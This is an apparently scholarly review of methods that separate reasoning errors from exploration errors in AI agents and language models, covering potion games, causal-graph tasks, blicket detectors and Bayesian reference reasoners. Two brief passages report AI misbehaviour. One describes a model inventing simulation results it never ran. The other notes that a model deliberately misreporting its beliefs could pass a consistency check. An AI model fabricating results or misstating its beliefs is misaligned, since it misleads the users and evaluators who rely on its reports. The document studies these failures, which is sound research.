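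| Action | Value if pairs are known | Probability | Value if pairs are unknown | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use green | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Leave the stone | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Use red again | −1 | 0.09 | −1 | 0.16 |

Over ten such episodes, an agent uses green seven times, leaves the stone twice and uses red once. The log-likelihood is −8.08 for the reference with pairs and −9.62 for the one without, so these choices are about 4.7 times (exp(1.54)) as probable if the agent knows about pairs. Fitting β separately for each reference gives a ratio of about 4.1. With only ten choices, both ratios are only modest evidence that the agent knows about pairs.

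The better of two references can still describe an agent poorly. Suppose another agent used red again all ten times. That record is about 230 times as probable under the reference without pairs as under the other reference, but choosing among the three actions at random would make it about 2,000 times as probable as the reference without pairs does. Neither reference describes this agent, which is ignoring or misreading its results. Fitting β would reveal the problem, because the best value is zero for both references, and at that value they tie.

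With β fixed, ten choices by an agent that chooses at random typically favour the reference without pairs by about 8 to 1, even though the agent has no beliefs at all. This happens because a reference that knows less spreads its predictions more evenly, so it makes smaller errors about random choices.

Different knowledge can also lead to the same actions. An agent might follow the rule "repeat what worked and switch after a failure" without knowing that the potions are opposites. With only two potions, it behaves exactly like an agent that does know this. Adding a third bottle with an unrelated effect would distinguish them. After red fails, the agent that knows red and green are opposites should try green next, while the other has no reason to prefer green to the new bottle.

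### The potion pairs in Alchemy

The two models of an Alchemy player described earlier, one with the fixed potion pairs and one without, are reference policies of this kind. Suppose the green potion has just turned a purple stone blue and raised its value. The policy with the pairs predicts that the red potion will turn a blue stone purple and lower its value, while the policy without them has to test red to determine its effect.

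The random heuristic has no beliefs about potions, yet its actions fitted the policy without pairs better than the policy with them, as a random player's do in the small example. Unaided V-MPO's similar result therefore doesn't show that it was learning about each colour separately, since it may have learned nothing about any colour. A third policy that ignored the chemistry would help to tell these explanations apart. Wang and colleagues rightly conclude only that V-MPO made no strategic use of the pairs.

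Both policies also plan poorly because they look only one action ahead. When an edge is missing, the best route to a 15-point stone may begin with an action that lowers the stone's value, which such a policy treats as a mistake. An agent that knows the pairs can therefore look as if it doesn't. Suppose it has worked out from green that red will lower the stone's value, but uses red anyway as the first step of a detour. The policy with pairs gives that choice a lower probability than the policy without pairs, for which red is untested. The policy with pairs still fitted the ideal observer's choices better, so these detours did not outweigh the rest of its choices. For an unfamiliar agent, experimenters could restrict the comparison to decisions where no detour is available and the two policies disagree.

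### Beating a reference that knows only correlations

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares scores instead of action probabilities. One of its reference agents has complete information about the correlations in the task but does not distinguish between observing a variable's value and setting it.

Each episode has five variables that influence one another. A variable's value is the sum of the values of its parents (the variables that directly influence it), each multiplied by −1 or 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One variable without parents is always hidden. The agent has four steps to gather information. The environment then sets one visible variable to −5 and shows the agent which one. The agent picks a variable and earns its value. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and merely avoiding the variable set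 to −5 earns about 0.

The associative reference gets the exact joint distribution of the variables and picks the variable with the highest expected value, given that a particular variable *is* −5. The cause-effect reference gets the true graph and picks the variable with the highest expected value when the environment *sets* that particular variable to −5. The cause-effect reference is an oracle because the graph gives it the hidden structure.

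Suppose the hidden variable is H and, apart from noise, A = H, B = A, C = −A and D = A − B. The environment sets B to −5.

| Variable | Expected value if B is seen at −5 | Expected value if B is set to −5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3.3 | 0 |
| C | 3.3 | 0 |
| D | 1.7 | 5 |

If B had reached −5 by itself, A would probably be very low too, which would make C high. But setting B has no effect on A or C. The associative reference picks C and earns 0 on average, while the cause-effect reference picks D and earns 5.

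Dasgupta and colleagues meta-trained LSTM agents using only reward. They tested the agents on 408 of the 59,049 possible graphs and excluded these graphs, and any relabelled versions of them, from training. In the most informative condition, the agent never saw the effect of an intervention while gathering information. It could only choose a variable and see a sample in which that variable happened to equal 5. It still scored significantly higher than the associative reference (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵).

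The associative reference gets the highest score that correlations alone allow, and it had the exact distribution, whereas the agent had four samples. Better knowledge of the correlations therefore can't explain the agent's advantage. The advantage also appeared only when the variable set to −5 had parents. When a variable has no parents, seeing its value and setting it have the same implications for the other variables, so the two references make the same choice. An unrelated advantage wouldn't be expected to depend on whether the variable had parents.

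An agent can beat the associative reference without complete causal reasoning, though. In all of these graphs, variables have a fixed order, and each can influence only later ones. If the agent's inputs keep that order, it can learn the direction of influence once, during meta-training, rather than in each episode. An agent that knew only the correlations and that setting a variable never changes an earlier one would avoid some of the associative reference's mistakes. Using such an agent as another reference would show how much of the advantage over the associative reference comes from this rule.

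Agents that could set variables while gathering information did only marginally better overall than the agent limited to observation (p = 0.06). The difference was clear (p = 10⁻⁵) in episodes where the hidden variable influenced both the variable set to −5 and another one, because observation alone generally can't determine the effect of an intervention in such cases. Dasgupta and colleagues note that without noise, setting each of the four visible variables once is enough for a perfect score. Noise of 0.1 is small compared with a value of 5, so an agent that can intervene should be able to avoid most of its shortfall from the oracle, while an agent that can only observe can't avoid part of it.

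A third kind of agent had to say which variable would have been highest in the last information step if the environment had set a different variable. The matching reference agent knows the graph and works out the noise in that step. Agents trained on these questions outscored the ordinary interventional agents (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵), but only where several variables tied for the highest expected value, so the noise determined which was highest. The gain can be small even when it is highly statistically significant. If two variables tie and each has independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, knowing the noise adds about 0.06 points on average.

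The ranking of the agents was the same on graphs with six variables, of which there are about 14 million.

### Machines that need one object or all of them

Psychologists study a simpler kind of causal learning with the blicket detector, a machine that turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Any one blicket turns it on under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires all of them. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

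*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models reliably inferred disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones. This held across model families, sizes and prompts, and performance fell further as tasks became more complex. Adults have a similar bias, and the models' inferences resembled adults' more than children's.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people and six models the same task with four objects, two of which were causes. Each learner could test any combination of objects. The table shows how many identified both the two causes and the rule.

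| Learner | Conjunctive | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The gap is very large for DeepSeek Reasoner but almost absent for GPT-5, so it isn't a fixed property of language models.

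Samiei and colleagues argue that conjunctive rules take more evidence to identify. If A alone turns the machine on, that is strong evidence about A, but if A and B turn it on together, one of them might have been enough. An exact count seems to support this. With four objects, at least one of them a cause, there are 15 hypotheses about which objects are causes under each rule. Testing each object alone leaves one hypothesis if the rule is "A or B", but eleven if it is "A and B", because the machine stays off every time.

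But the result reverses if the learner tests the four groups of three objects, leaving out a different object each time. Under "A and B", the machine stays off whenever A or B is missing, and only one hypothesis fits the results. Under "A or B", the machine turns on every time, and eleven hypotheses still fit. The two rules are symmetric, since a conjunctive machine stays off if any cause is absent and a disjunctive machine turns on if any cause is present. Any testing plan that works quickly for one rule therefore has a counterpart that works equally quickly for the other.

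So conjunctive rules don't inherently take more evidence to identify. They take longer for learners who test single objects before pairs, as adults in the experiment tended to do. These adults averaged 9.6 tests under conjunctive rules and 6.4 under disjunctive ones. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children took almost the same number of actions under both rules, 12.45 and 12.39. Testing single objects first is sensible for someone who expects them to work, so a bias towards disjunctive rules may also influence which evidence the learner collects.

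Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, propose a different fault in exploration: models mainly run tests they expect to confirm their current guess. Eleven models had to discover a rule about three numbers by proposing examples. Models that more often tried examples contradicting their guess tended to have higher success rates. Prompting them to consider opposites or counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent. Models fine-tuned on the resulting behaviour also did better on a blicket task, so the choice of tests probably accounts for some of the errors there.

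Their measure needs careful interpretation in blicket tasks, however, because a confirmatory test can still refute a guess. A learner who believes "A or B" and tests A alone expects the machine to turn on, so the test counts as confirmatory. If the true rule is "A and B", the machine stays off, which refutes the belief. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when the true rule is narrower than the guess, as it is here. Confirmatory testing also doesn't explain all the differences between models. When the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 percent even though it tested its guesses less critically.

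### A skewed prior or a missing hypothesis

A learner that favours disjunctive rules may think conjunctive rules are improbable, or it may not consider them at all. These two cases can look the same until the evidence is conclusive. The table shows what three exact reasoners would conclude about a machine and two objects.

| Reasoner | A and B together turn it on | A and B have also each failed alone |
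|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | One object may be enough, or both may be needed | Both are needed |
| Prior skewed towards disjunctive rules | One object is probably enough | Both are needed |
| No conjunctive hypothesis | One object is enough | No hypothesis remains |

A skewed prior can therefore explain errors on ambiguous evidence but not on conclusive evidence, because a hypothesis that makes the results impossible is ruled out whatever its prior. The exception is when the reasoner thinks the machine can respond wrongly. If it expects a wrong response in one test out of ten, the three results favour "A and B" over "A or B" by only 81 to 1, so a reasoner with prior odds of 200 to 1 in favour of "A or B" would still believe "A or B".

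GX-Chen and colleagues report that models struggled with the conjunctive rule even when the evidence for it was at least as strong as for the disjunctive one, which counts against a simple shortage of evidence as the explanation. They reduced the bias significantly by sampling hypotheses from the model and eliminating those that the evidence contradicted. Since the hypotheses came from the model, it could evidently produce conjunctive ones when prompted, which suggests that it gave them too little weight rather than lacking them. But the method also eliminated hypotheses explicitly, so part of the gain may come from better inference.

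A bias about the type of rule doesn't explain every error either. In Samiei and colleagues' experiment, when models named the wrong set of objects, they usually got just one object wrong. A reasoner whose only fault was a preference for disjunctive rules would have no particular reason to make this mistake, whereas leaving one object untested or forgetting one result would easily produce it.

People and models can also differ in which causes they consider. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) asked more than 20 language models to judge situations in which two causes could produce the same effect. A small, interpretable model fitted the language models' judgements well, and most of the language models followed the stated rules more strictly than people did. People seemed to allow for causes that the problem did not mention. They appear to make errors when compared with a reference agent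 that considers only the stated causes, but their judgements may be reasonable if other causes are included.

### Rules outside the stated set

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the true rule is outside the set the agent was given. Their prompt described conjunctive and disjunctive rules, and agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right in every episode with either kind. This may be because the model was better or because the prompt named both kinds of rule.

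In the main experiment, the machine had five objects and began with a conjunctive rule such as "A and B". After a certain number of activations, the rule changed without warning to "C, D and E". As with the change of chemistry in text Alchemy, an exact reasoner that assumes a fixed rule then has no hypothesis that fits the evidence. Alderete and colleagues compared an unaided agent with two others. One was instructed to test single objects, test combinations, evaluate hypotheses and verify the answer, in stages. The other also had monitors, which used a second language model to look for signs of an unexpected kind of rule and then added that possibility to the instructions.

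| Agent | Answered before seeing any effect of the change | Correct after seeing new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 7 of 50 | 22 of 30 |
| Staged instructions | 14 of 50 | 31 of 33 |
| Instructions and monitors | 3 of 50 | 41 of 43 |

The remaining episodes ended before the rule changed. The agents in the first column gave the old rule, which was wrong by then. An ideal observer limited to fixed rules would have given the same answer from the same evidence, so these errors don't show faulty inference. A prior that allowed for changes could have justified more testing.

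Once the agents had seen new evidence, none of them gave the old answer. Even the unaided agent found the new rule in most of these episodes, so it could consider possibilities that the prompt had not mentioned. In all eight of its errors, it named all five objects as causes. A learner might give this answer after seeing the machine turn on with everything on it, but removing A and seeing the machine stay on would refute this answer. The agent therefore seems more likely to have stopped testing too early than to have been unable to consider the right rule.

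The staged instructions improved accuracy in these episodes (p = 0.038), and the monitors mainly stopped the agent from answering too soon (p = 0.003). The accuracy comparison is less reliable because it includes only episodes in which the agent continued past the change, and those may differ between agents in other ways. Alderete and colleagues also adopted this measure only after an earlier run had revealed premature answers.

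Supplying the missing hypothesis did not reliably help with two other kinds of rule. When the order of the objects mattered, the unaided agent was right in 20 percent of episodes and the agent with monitors in 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the correct objects worked only 70 percent of the time, the monitor for unreliable machines triggered in 77 percent of episodes, but accuracy was 73 percent with monitors and 77 percent without. An agent that suspects the machine is unreliable still has to repeat its tests often enough to tell a blicket that failed by chance from an object that never works.

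## Separating inference from exploration by exchanging evidence

An agent that names the wrong blickets may have run uninformative tests or misread the results of good ones. An experimenter can find out which by giving the agent and the ideal observer each other's evidence. If the ideal observer is still uncertain after seeing the agent's evidence, the agent explored too little. If the agent gets the answer wrong even with the ideal observer's evidence, its inference is at fault.

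### Four combinations of evidence and reasoner

Suppose a computer picks a number from 1 to 8 at random. A player asks three yes-or-no questions and then has to name the number. The ideal observer asks whether the number is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, in {1, 2, 5, 6} and in {1, 3, 5, 7}, and the three answers always identify it. A faulty agent asks whether the number is 1, whether it is 2 and whether it is 3. It also forgets the answer to the first question, no matter who chose the question. The table gives the chance of naming the right number.

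| Who chose the questions | Agent draws the conclusion | Ideal observer draws the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 37.5% | 50% |
| Ideal observer | 50% | 100% |

With the agent's questions, the ideal observer can identify the number if it is 1, 2 or 3, but otherwise has to guess among five numbers. It succeeds in half of all games and loses the other half only because of the questions. With the ideal observer's questions, the agent is left with two candidates because of its forgetfulness, so it also succeeds half of the time and loses the other games only because of its inference.

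As in the potion game, the two repairs interact. Either one alone would add 12.5 points to the unaided agent's 37.5, but both together would add 62.5. Comparing each of the two mixed cells with 100 percent is therefore more revealing, because only one thing is wrong in each cell.

Posterior entropy gives a finer measure of the agent's evidence. The exact belief has 3 bits of entropy at the start and an average of 1.45 bits after the agent's three questions. The analyses of V-MPO's evidence in Alchemy and Gemini's in Feature World used this half of the design.

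To judge a question before the answer arrives, we need its expected information gain. For a belief b and an action a, it is

EIG(a) = H(b) − Σ_o p(o | b, a) H(b_{a,o})

where H is the entropy and b_{a,o} is the belief after action a and observation o. Since the answers in the number game contain no noise, the best next question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. Asking whether the number is in {1, 2, 3, 4} has an expected gain of 1 bit, and asking whether it is 1 has an expected gain of 0.54 bits. The actual gain from the second question is 3 bits after a yes and 0.19 bits after a no, so an agent can ask a poor question and get lucky.

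Whoever supplies the evidence should choose it without using knowledge of the hidden structure. Otherwise the choice itself reveals information about that structure, as the informed player's choices did in the recordings of the potion game, and the exact posterior would have to account for that.

### Three of the four cells for language models

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compares three sequences of beliefs. In the first, a language model chooses experiments and states its belief after each result. The second applies Bayes' rule to the evidence the model collected. In the third, an exact reasoner chooses experiments by expected information gain and updates its belief exactly. The paper does not test the fourth combination, in which the model would state its beliefs after seeing the exact reasoner's evidence.

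Let p_model be the model's stated belief, p_exact the exact posterior on the model's evidence, and p_active the exact reasoner's belief on its own evidence. The measure of inference is the KL divergence

Σ_θ p_exact(θ) log [p_exact(θ) / p_model(θ)]

Both beliefs in this formula rest on the same evidence, so bad experiments can't raise it directly. It is especially large when the model discards a hypothesis that is still plausible. The measure of overall performance is the posterior-mass gap, p_active(θ*) − p_model(θ*), where θ* is the true hypothesis. This gap mixes inference with exploration, as we can see by splitting it:

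p_active(θ*) − p_model(θ*) = [p_active(θ*) − p_exact(θ*)] + [p_exact(θ*) − p_model(θ*)]

The first bracket compares two sets of evidence under exact reasoning, and the second compares two reasoners on the same evidence.

However, a small gap doesn't prove that the model's beliefs are accurate. Suppose the exact posterior gives two hypotheses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An agent that reports these probabilities puts an average of 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52 on the truth, while an agent that puts all its probability on the likelier hypothesis averages 0.6. The posterior-mass gap therefore doesn't guarantee what Filbry and colleagues argue, that an overconfident model may win a single run but will lose to the exact reasoner on average. A logarithmic score would guarantee this for any given evidence, and the KL divergence does expose the overconfidence.

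In ProteinWorld, one of the two tasks, the model has to classify a fictional protein by measuring its hidden attributes. The prompt contains the prior and every probability needed for an exact calculation, so the model only has to reason correctly. There are five worlds, each with eight classes and six experiments. Each class was the right answer once per world, which gives 40 runs of six steps.

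The other task is 20 Questions, with 40 target animals. Nobody can write down the correct probability of every answer for every animal, so the reference uses the model's own judgements. The model estimates how likely each animal on its list is to produce each answer, and Bayes' rule combines these estimates. The model also judges directly how well each animal fits all the answers so far. If it estimates that each of ten answers has a probability of 0.99 for one animal and 0.9 for another, the exact posterior favours the first by 2.6 to 1, so a model that rates both equally is inconsistent. But a model that believes whales are fish can still match the reference perfectly, because the reference uses the same mistaken estimates.

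Filbry and colleagues tested five open models without reasoning, so the models had to give their probabilities at once. All five moved far from the exact posterior after a few experiments, and the posterior-mass gap rose above 30 points in both tasks. In one ProteinWorld example, a measurement was 29 times as probable under one class as under another, and the other two classes were practically ruled out. The exact posterior was 0.967 to 0.033. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, favoured the right class but badly underestimated the strength of the evidence, giving 0.643 to 0.357.

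With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave the exact answer to three decimal places. The three newer open models, which all have a reasoning mode, stayed close to the exact posterior throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact reasoner's performance. In 20 Questions, reasoning greatly reduced both measures, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

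A hard version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the posterior, so an accurate answer requires simulation. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, with and without the ability to run code. The table shows the model's beliefs after two experiments in a small example with four classes.

| Who calculated the belief | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
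| Exact reasoner | 36% | 22% | 16% | 26% |
| Gemini with code | 37% | 21% | 15% | 27% |
| Gemini without code | 10% | 1% | 4% | 85% |
| Gemini without code, told not to simulate | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0% |

Without code, Gemini set up the problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation, but then invented results as though it had run one. When told not to simulate, it used rough approximations that ruled out two plausible classes. With code, it wrote a correct simulation, and its performance across the 40 runs matched the exact reasoner's. The code gave Gemini no new information about the protein, so its original failure was in inference, specifically in calculation.

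From these figures, the KL divergence is about 1.5 bits with reasoning only, about 7 bits when Gemini was told not to simulate, and below 0.01 bits with code. The 7-bit figure depends heavily on how Filbry and colleagues handle probabilities of zero. A zero would make the divergence infinite, so they replace it with one in a million. With one in a thousand, the divergence would be about 2.8 bits. Large average divergences therefore show that a model wrongly ruled something out, but their exact size means little.

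By the end of a run, the ProteinWorld gaps are probably due much more to inference than to exploration. In the published example of the simple version, each experiment reveals a different attribute exactly. If the larger worlds work the same way, an agent that runs all six experiments in six steps ends up with the same evidence whatever order it runs them in. Poor exploration could hurt an agent only by delaying the useful results or by making it repeat an experiment.

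20 Questions leaves far more room for bad choices. Filbry and colleagues used it to compare models that reasoned on their own with BED-LLM, a program that takes only candidates, questions and individual probabilities from a model and does the remaining calculations itself. The unaided models did as well as BED-LLM and sometimes better. Such a program was a sensible remedy for poor inference two years earlier, but it seemed unnecessary for these models in this game.

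### Experiments supplied by the experimenter

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) supplied a model with evidence it had not chosen. The model had to find which variables directly cause an outcome Y, and the variables had meaningless names so that prior knowledge couldn't help. The task is difficult because a variable can also affect Y indirectly. If X changes M and M changes Y, changing X also changes Y. Only an experiment that holds M fixed shows that X is not a direct cause.

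Claude Sonnet 4.6 received one experiment per candidate in each of 15 simulated systems. It found exactly the right set of direct causes in 14 systems when the experiments held all other candidates fixed, and in 9 when they didn't. Both conditions used the same systems, and a paired test would give p = 0.06 even if every system with different outcomes favored the first condition, so the difference is only suggestive. The 14 successes are better evidence that the model can usually draw the right conclusion from experiments that hold the other candidates fixed.

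Claude rarely designs controlled experiments itself. In another 15 runs, Liu and colleagues showed it the true causal graph and asked it only to estimate the effect sizes. It still ran no controlled experiments, so being shown the structure did not fix its choice of tests.

The budget was large enough for a competent strategy to succeed. A standard statistical procedure that screens the variables and then runs one controlled experiment per candidate found the right causes in 299 of 300 trials. This procedure isn't Bayes-optimal, but its success shows that the agent's failures were avoidable.

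Across 3,779 episodes with 13 models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5 percent of errors to experimental design. This figure is weak evidence of how well the models reason, because the method assigns each error to the earliest step that failed. If a model never tests a variable, its error can't be classified as misreading the result. Increasing the budget 125-fold shows how one failure can hide another. The success rate rose from 17 to 78 percent, and the share of errors from untested variables fell from 90 percent to zero. The share from uncontrolled tests rose from 6 to 81 percent, though only 16 errors remained to classify at the largest budget.

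Three models ran no controlled experiments until they were given a written five-step procedure. With it, they ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode and found the right causes in 87, 73 and 40 percent of systems. GPT-6 Astra found the right causes in 100 percent of systems without the procedure, so some language models can explore well in this task without help.

An agent can also choose experiments well but still fall short of the reference. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro chose conditions for identifying the mechanism of a chemical reaction. It identified the mechanism more often, and with less uncertainty remaining, than a method that spreads experiments evenly or one that uses Bayesian optimisation. A reference that chose experiments by expected information gain was more accurate still. But the reference could simulate experiments and refit the candidate mechanisms before each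 choice, so part of its advantage may come from these tools.

### An exact posterior with an undisclosed prior

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, removed the choice of evidence entirely. The hidden structure is a short program for a very simple computer with five instructions. They ran all 86 million valid programs up to a length of 13 instructions and gave shorter ones more weight. After a model has seen some examples of a program's inputs and outputs, the exact probability that a new input x produces output s is

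P(s | x, examples) = (weight of matching programs that output s for x) / (weight of all matching programs)

If only two programs still match and one has four times the weight of the other, their predictions get probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

Ozelim and Zenil scored models on two tasks. In induction, the model sees up to eight examples and then predicts the output for a new input. In continuation, it sees an output one symbol at a time and predicts whether the next symbol is 0, 1 or the end. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers with the exact probabilities. A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 is the worst possible prediction, and 0.5 is the score of a simple reference that treats 0, 1 and the end as equally likely at every step.

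Of 81 model runs with usable probabilities, 78 scored below 0.5. Yet models answered up to 92 percent of induction questions correctly, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with the score. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, answered 86 percent correctly but scored 0.33.

These low scores may reflect the model's prior as well as its inference. The model is told that a fixed program produced the examples, but not which computer the program runs on or that shorter programs have more weight. A model with a different prior over programs could update perfectly and still disagree with the reference. In ProteinWorld the prompt includes the prior, so a divergence there is much stronger evidence of an inference failure.

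Task selection adds another mismatch. Ozelim and Zenil chose equal numbers of outputs of each length from three to eight symbols, although their prior favours shorter ones. The reference therefore gives the output a high probability of ending after one or two symbols, which never happens in the test. Its log-loss on the actual continuations averaged 2.65 bits per symbol, worse than the simple reference's 1.59. Predictions of when the output ends account for 89 percent of the measured divergence in this task. When they ignored these and compared only the predictions of 0 and 1, 69 of 80 runs still did worse than the simple reference.

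Ozelim and Zenil also have a test that allows for other priors. If an agent's prior gives the true sequence a probability w, its total log-loss on that sequence is exactly −log₂ w, because the probabilities of the successive symbols multiply to w. A total loss above 10 bits therefore means that the agent gave the true sequence a probability below 1/1,024. This happened in 86.7 percent of about 24,000 continuations. The simple reference loses log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per symbol, counting the end of the sequence as a symbol, so it exceeds 10 bits on the half of the tasks whose outputs have six or more symbols. The models did considerably worse, but with such short sequences an unusual prior remains a possible explanation.

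The models' changes of mind depend less on this prior. In induction, further examples turned a wrong answer into a right one 13,702 times and a right answer into a wrong one 6,545 times. The exact reasoner made 406 changes of the first kind and 46 of the second, and it later recovered from all 46. A rational agent can give up a right answer while it still considers a rival program plausible, but not once all the programs it considers possible agree. The models' frequent reversals suggest that many of them did not retain what earlier examples had ruled out. To measure inference more directly, Ozelim and Zenil propose telling models the computer, the prior and how the tasks were selected.

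### Evidence that someone else chose

The crossed design assumes that an agent can use another's evidence as well as it uses its own. Samiei and colleagues tested this with people in the blicket experiment described earlier, which had three groups of 102 adults. The first group chose their own tests. Each person in the second group watched the tests and results of one participant from the first. Those in the third group, called passive proposers, suggested tests but received the results of a matched participant's tests instead. Half of each group faced a conjunctive rule and half a disjunctive one. The table gives the results for the conjunctive rule.

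| Group | Named exactly the right objects | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their own tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched someone else's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests, got someone else's results | 12% | 57% |

Under the disjunctive rule, all groups generally did better, and those who chose their own tests again did best.

An ideal observer would draw the same conclusions whether it had chosen the tests or watched them. The fall from 69 to 45 percent is therefore an inference loss by the definition used here, but it doesn't show how well people reason when they explore for themselves. People who choose a test usually have a question in mind, which an observer has to work out. Observers also couldn't continue until they were satisfied, because their evidence ended when the active participant stopped. Testing only observers would have underestimated what people can infer from their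 own tests.

The passive proposers' result is harder to interpret. Samiei and colleagues take it as evidence that planning tests doesn't help unless people see what their own tests do. But a person who suggests testing A and then gets the result of testing B may connect the result with the wrong object. The 12 percent is close to the 6 percent expected from choosing a set of objects at random, so confusion may have kept the proposers from using much of the evidence.

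Samiei and colleagues also conclude that language models do not consistently benefit from choosing their own interventions. The published results for the six models cover only the condition in which the models chose their interventions, with 24 episodes per rule. They include no models that were given the same evidence instead of choosing it, so they can't show whether choosing helped.

This comparison would be cleaner with language models, because an experimenter can give the full record of one run to a fresh copy of the same model. The two copies have the same abilities and the same evidence, so a difference in their conclusions would measure the effect of having chosen the tests. If there is no difference, the experimenter can reasonably use evidence from the ideal observer to test the model's inference.

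### Stated beliefs and acted-on beliefs

Filbry and colleagues compute the KL divergence from the probabilities that the model states or assigns to an answer. If the model acts on something else, it may make good decisions even when those probabilities are inaccurate.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such discrepancies in medical diagnosis. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about whether the patient has the condition, the decision should give no further information about that.

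Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 percent probability of having a condition, and 60 of them have it. The model diagnoses the condition in 100 patients, of whom 50 are ill, and rules it out in the other 100, of whom 10 are ill. The stated probability is right on average, but it is the same for every patient, so the model is using information that this probability leaves out when it decides whom to diagnose.

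Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained significant information about the patient beyond the stated probability. The practical effect was usually small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error of a prediction by about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15 percent for Llama.

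They also checked whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. This held clearly in nine combinations and weakly in six, and Llama violated it in one. Passing both tests shows only that some near-rational agent with the stated belief could have made the same decisions, so a model that deliberately misreports its beliefs might also pass.

Noise in the reports may explain part of the discrepancy. If a model's answer varies from one conversation to the next, a single stated probability is an imprecise measurement of its belief. A decision from another conversation is a second measurement, so it can improve the prediction even if the model isn't hiding anything.

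Filbry and colleagues found a lot of this variation. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50 percent probability that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55 percent probability that a non-Democrat would. For almost every model and probability rule they tested, such contradictions appeared in more than half of the cases. When they asked the questions in the same conversation, contradictions fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to 1 case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They asked for the ProteinWorld beliefs in the same conversation as the evidence. This makes those beliefs more trustworthy, but it doesn't prove that the beliefs guided the choice of experiments.

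An experimenter can avoid relying on stated beliefs by scoring the agent's decisions instead. In the potion game, the experimenter can offer the agent several bets on which potion is good and see which ones it accepts. But the agent's attitude to risk may also affect which bets it accepts, so the test no longer isolates inference from control.

### When a wrong belief chooses the experiment

In the crossed design, an uninformative set of tests counts as an exploration failure even if a wrong belief caused it. An inference failure can affect every later question the agent asks, but the exact posterior on the agent's evidence shows only how much the agent's tests revealed, not why it chose them. The belief traps described by Zou and colleagues are the extreme case. Their proof assumes that an agent with a slightly different belief chooses only slightly different actions.

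Repeated questions are a practical sign of such a trap, and Zou and colleagues use them to decide when to end a training episode. If the agent treats all N remaining candidates as equally likely and the truth is among them, its distance from the truth is log N. Counting the candidates then shows when progress stops, but not whether poor inference or poor exploration stopped it.

One way to tell whether inference or exploration is at fault is to compute each question's expected information gain under both the agent's belief and the exact belief. In the number game, suppose the evidence has shown that the number is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, but the agent has forgotten this, thinks all eight numbers are possible, and asks whether the number is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. The question's expected gain is 1 bit under the agent's belief, the highest possible, but zero under the exact belief. The agent chose the best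 question for what it believed, so its inference is at fault. If it had remembered the evidence and still asked this question, the expected gain would be zero under both beliefs, and its exploration would be at fault.

This test needs a reliable measure of the agent's belief. Without one, an experimenter can give the agent the exact belief before each question, as in the experiments with belief-state input, and see whether its questions improve. ProteinWorld is well suited to comparing expected gains because Filbry and colleagues obtain the model's belief after each result and know the probability of every possible outcome.
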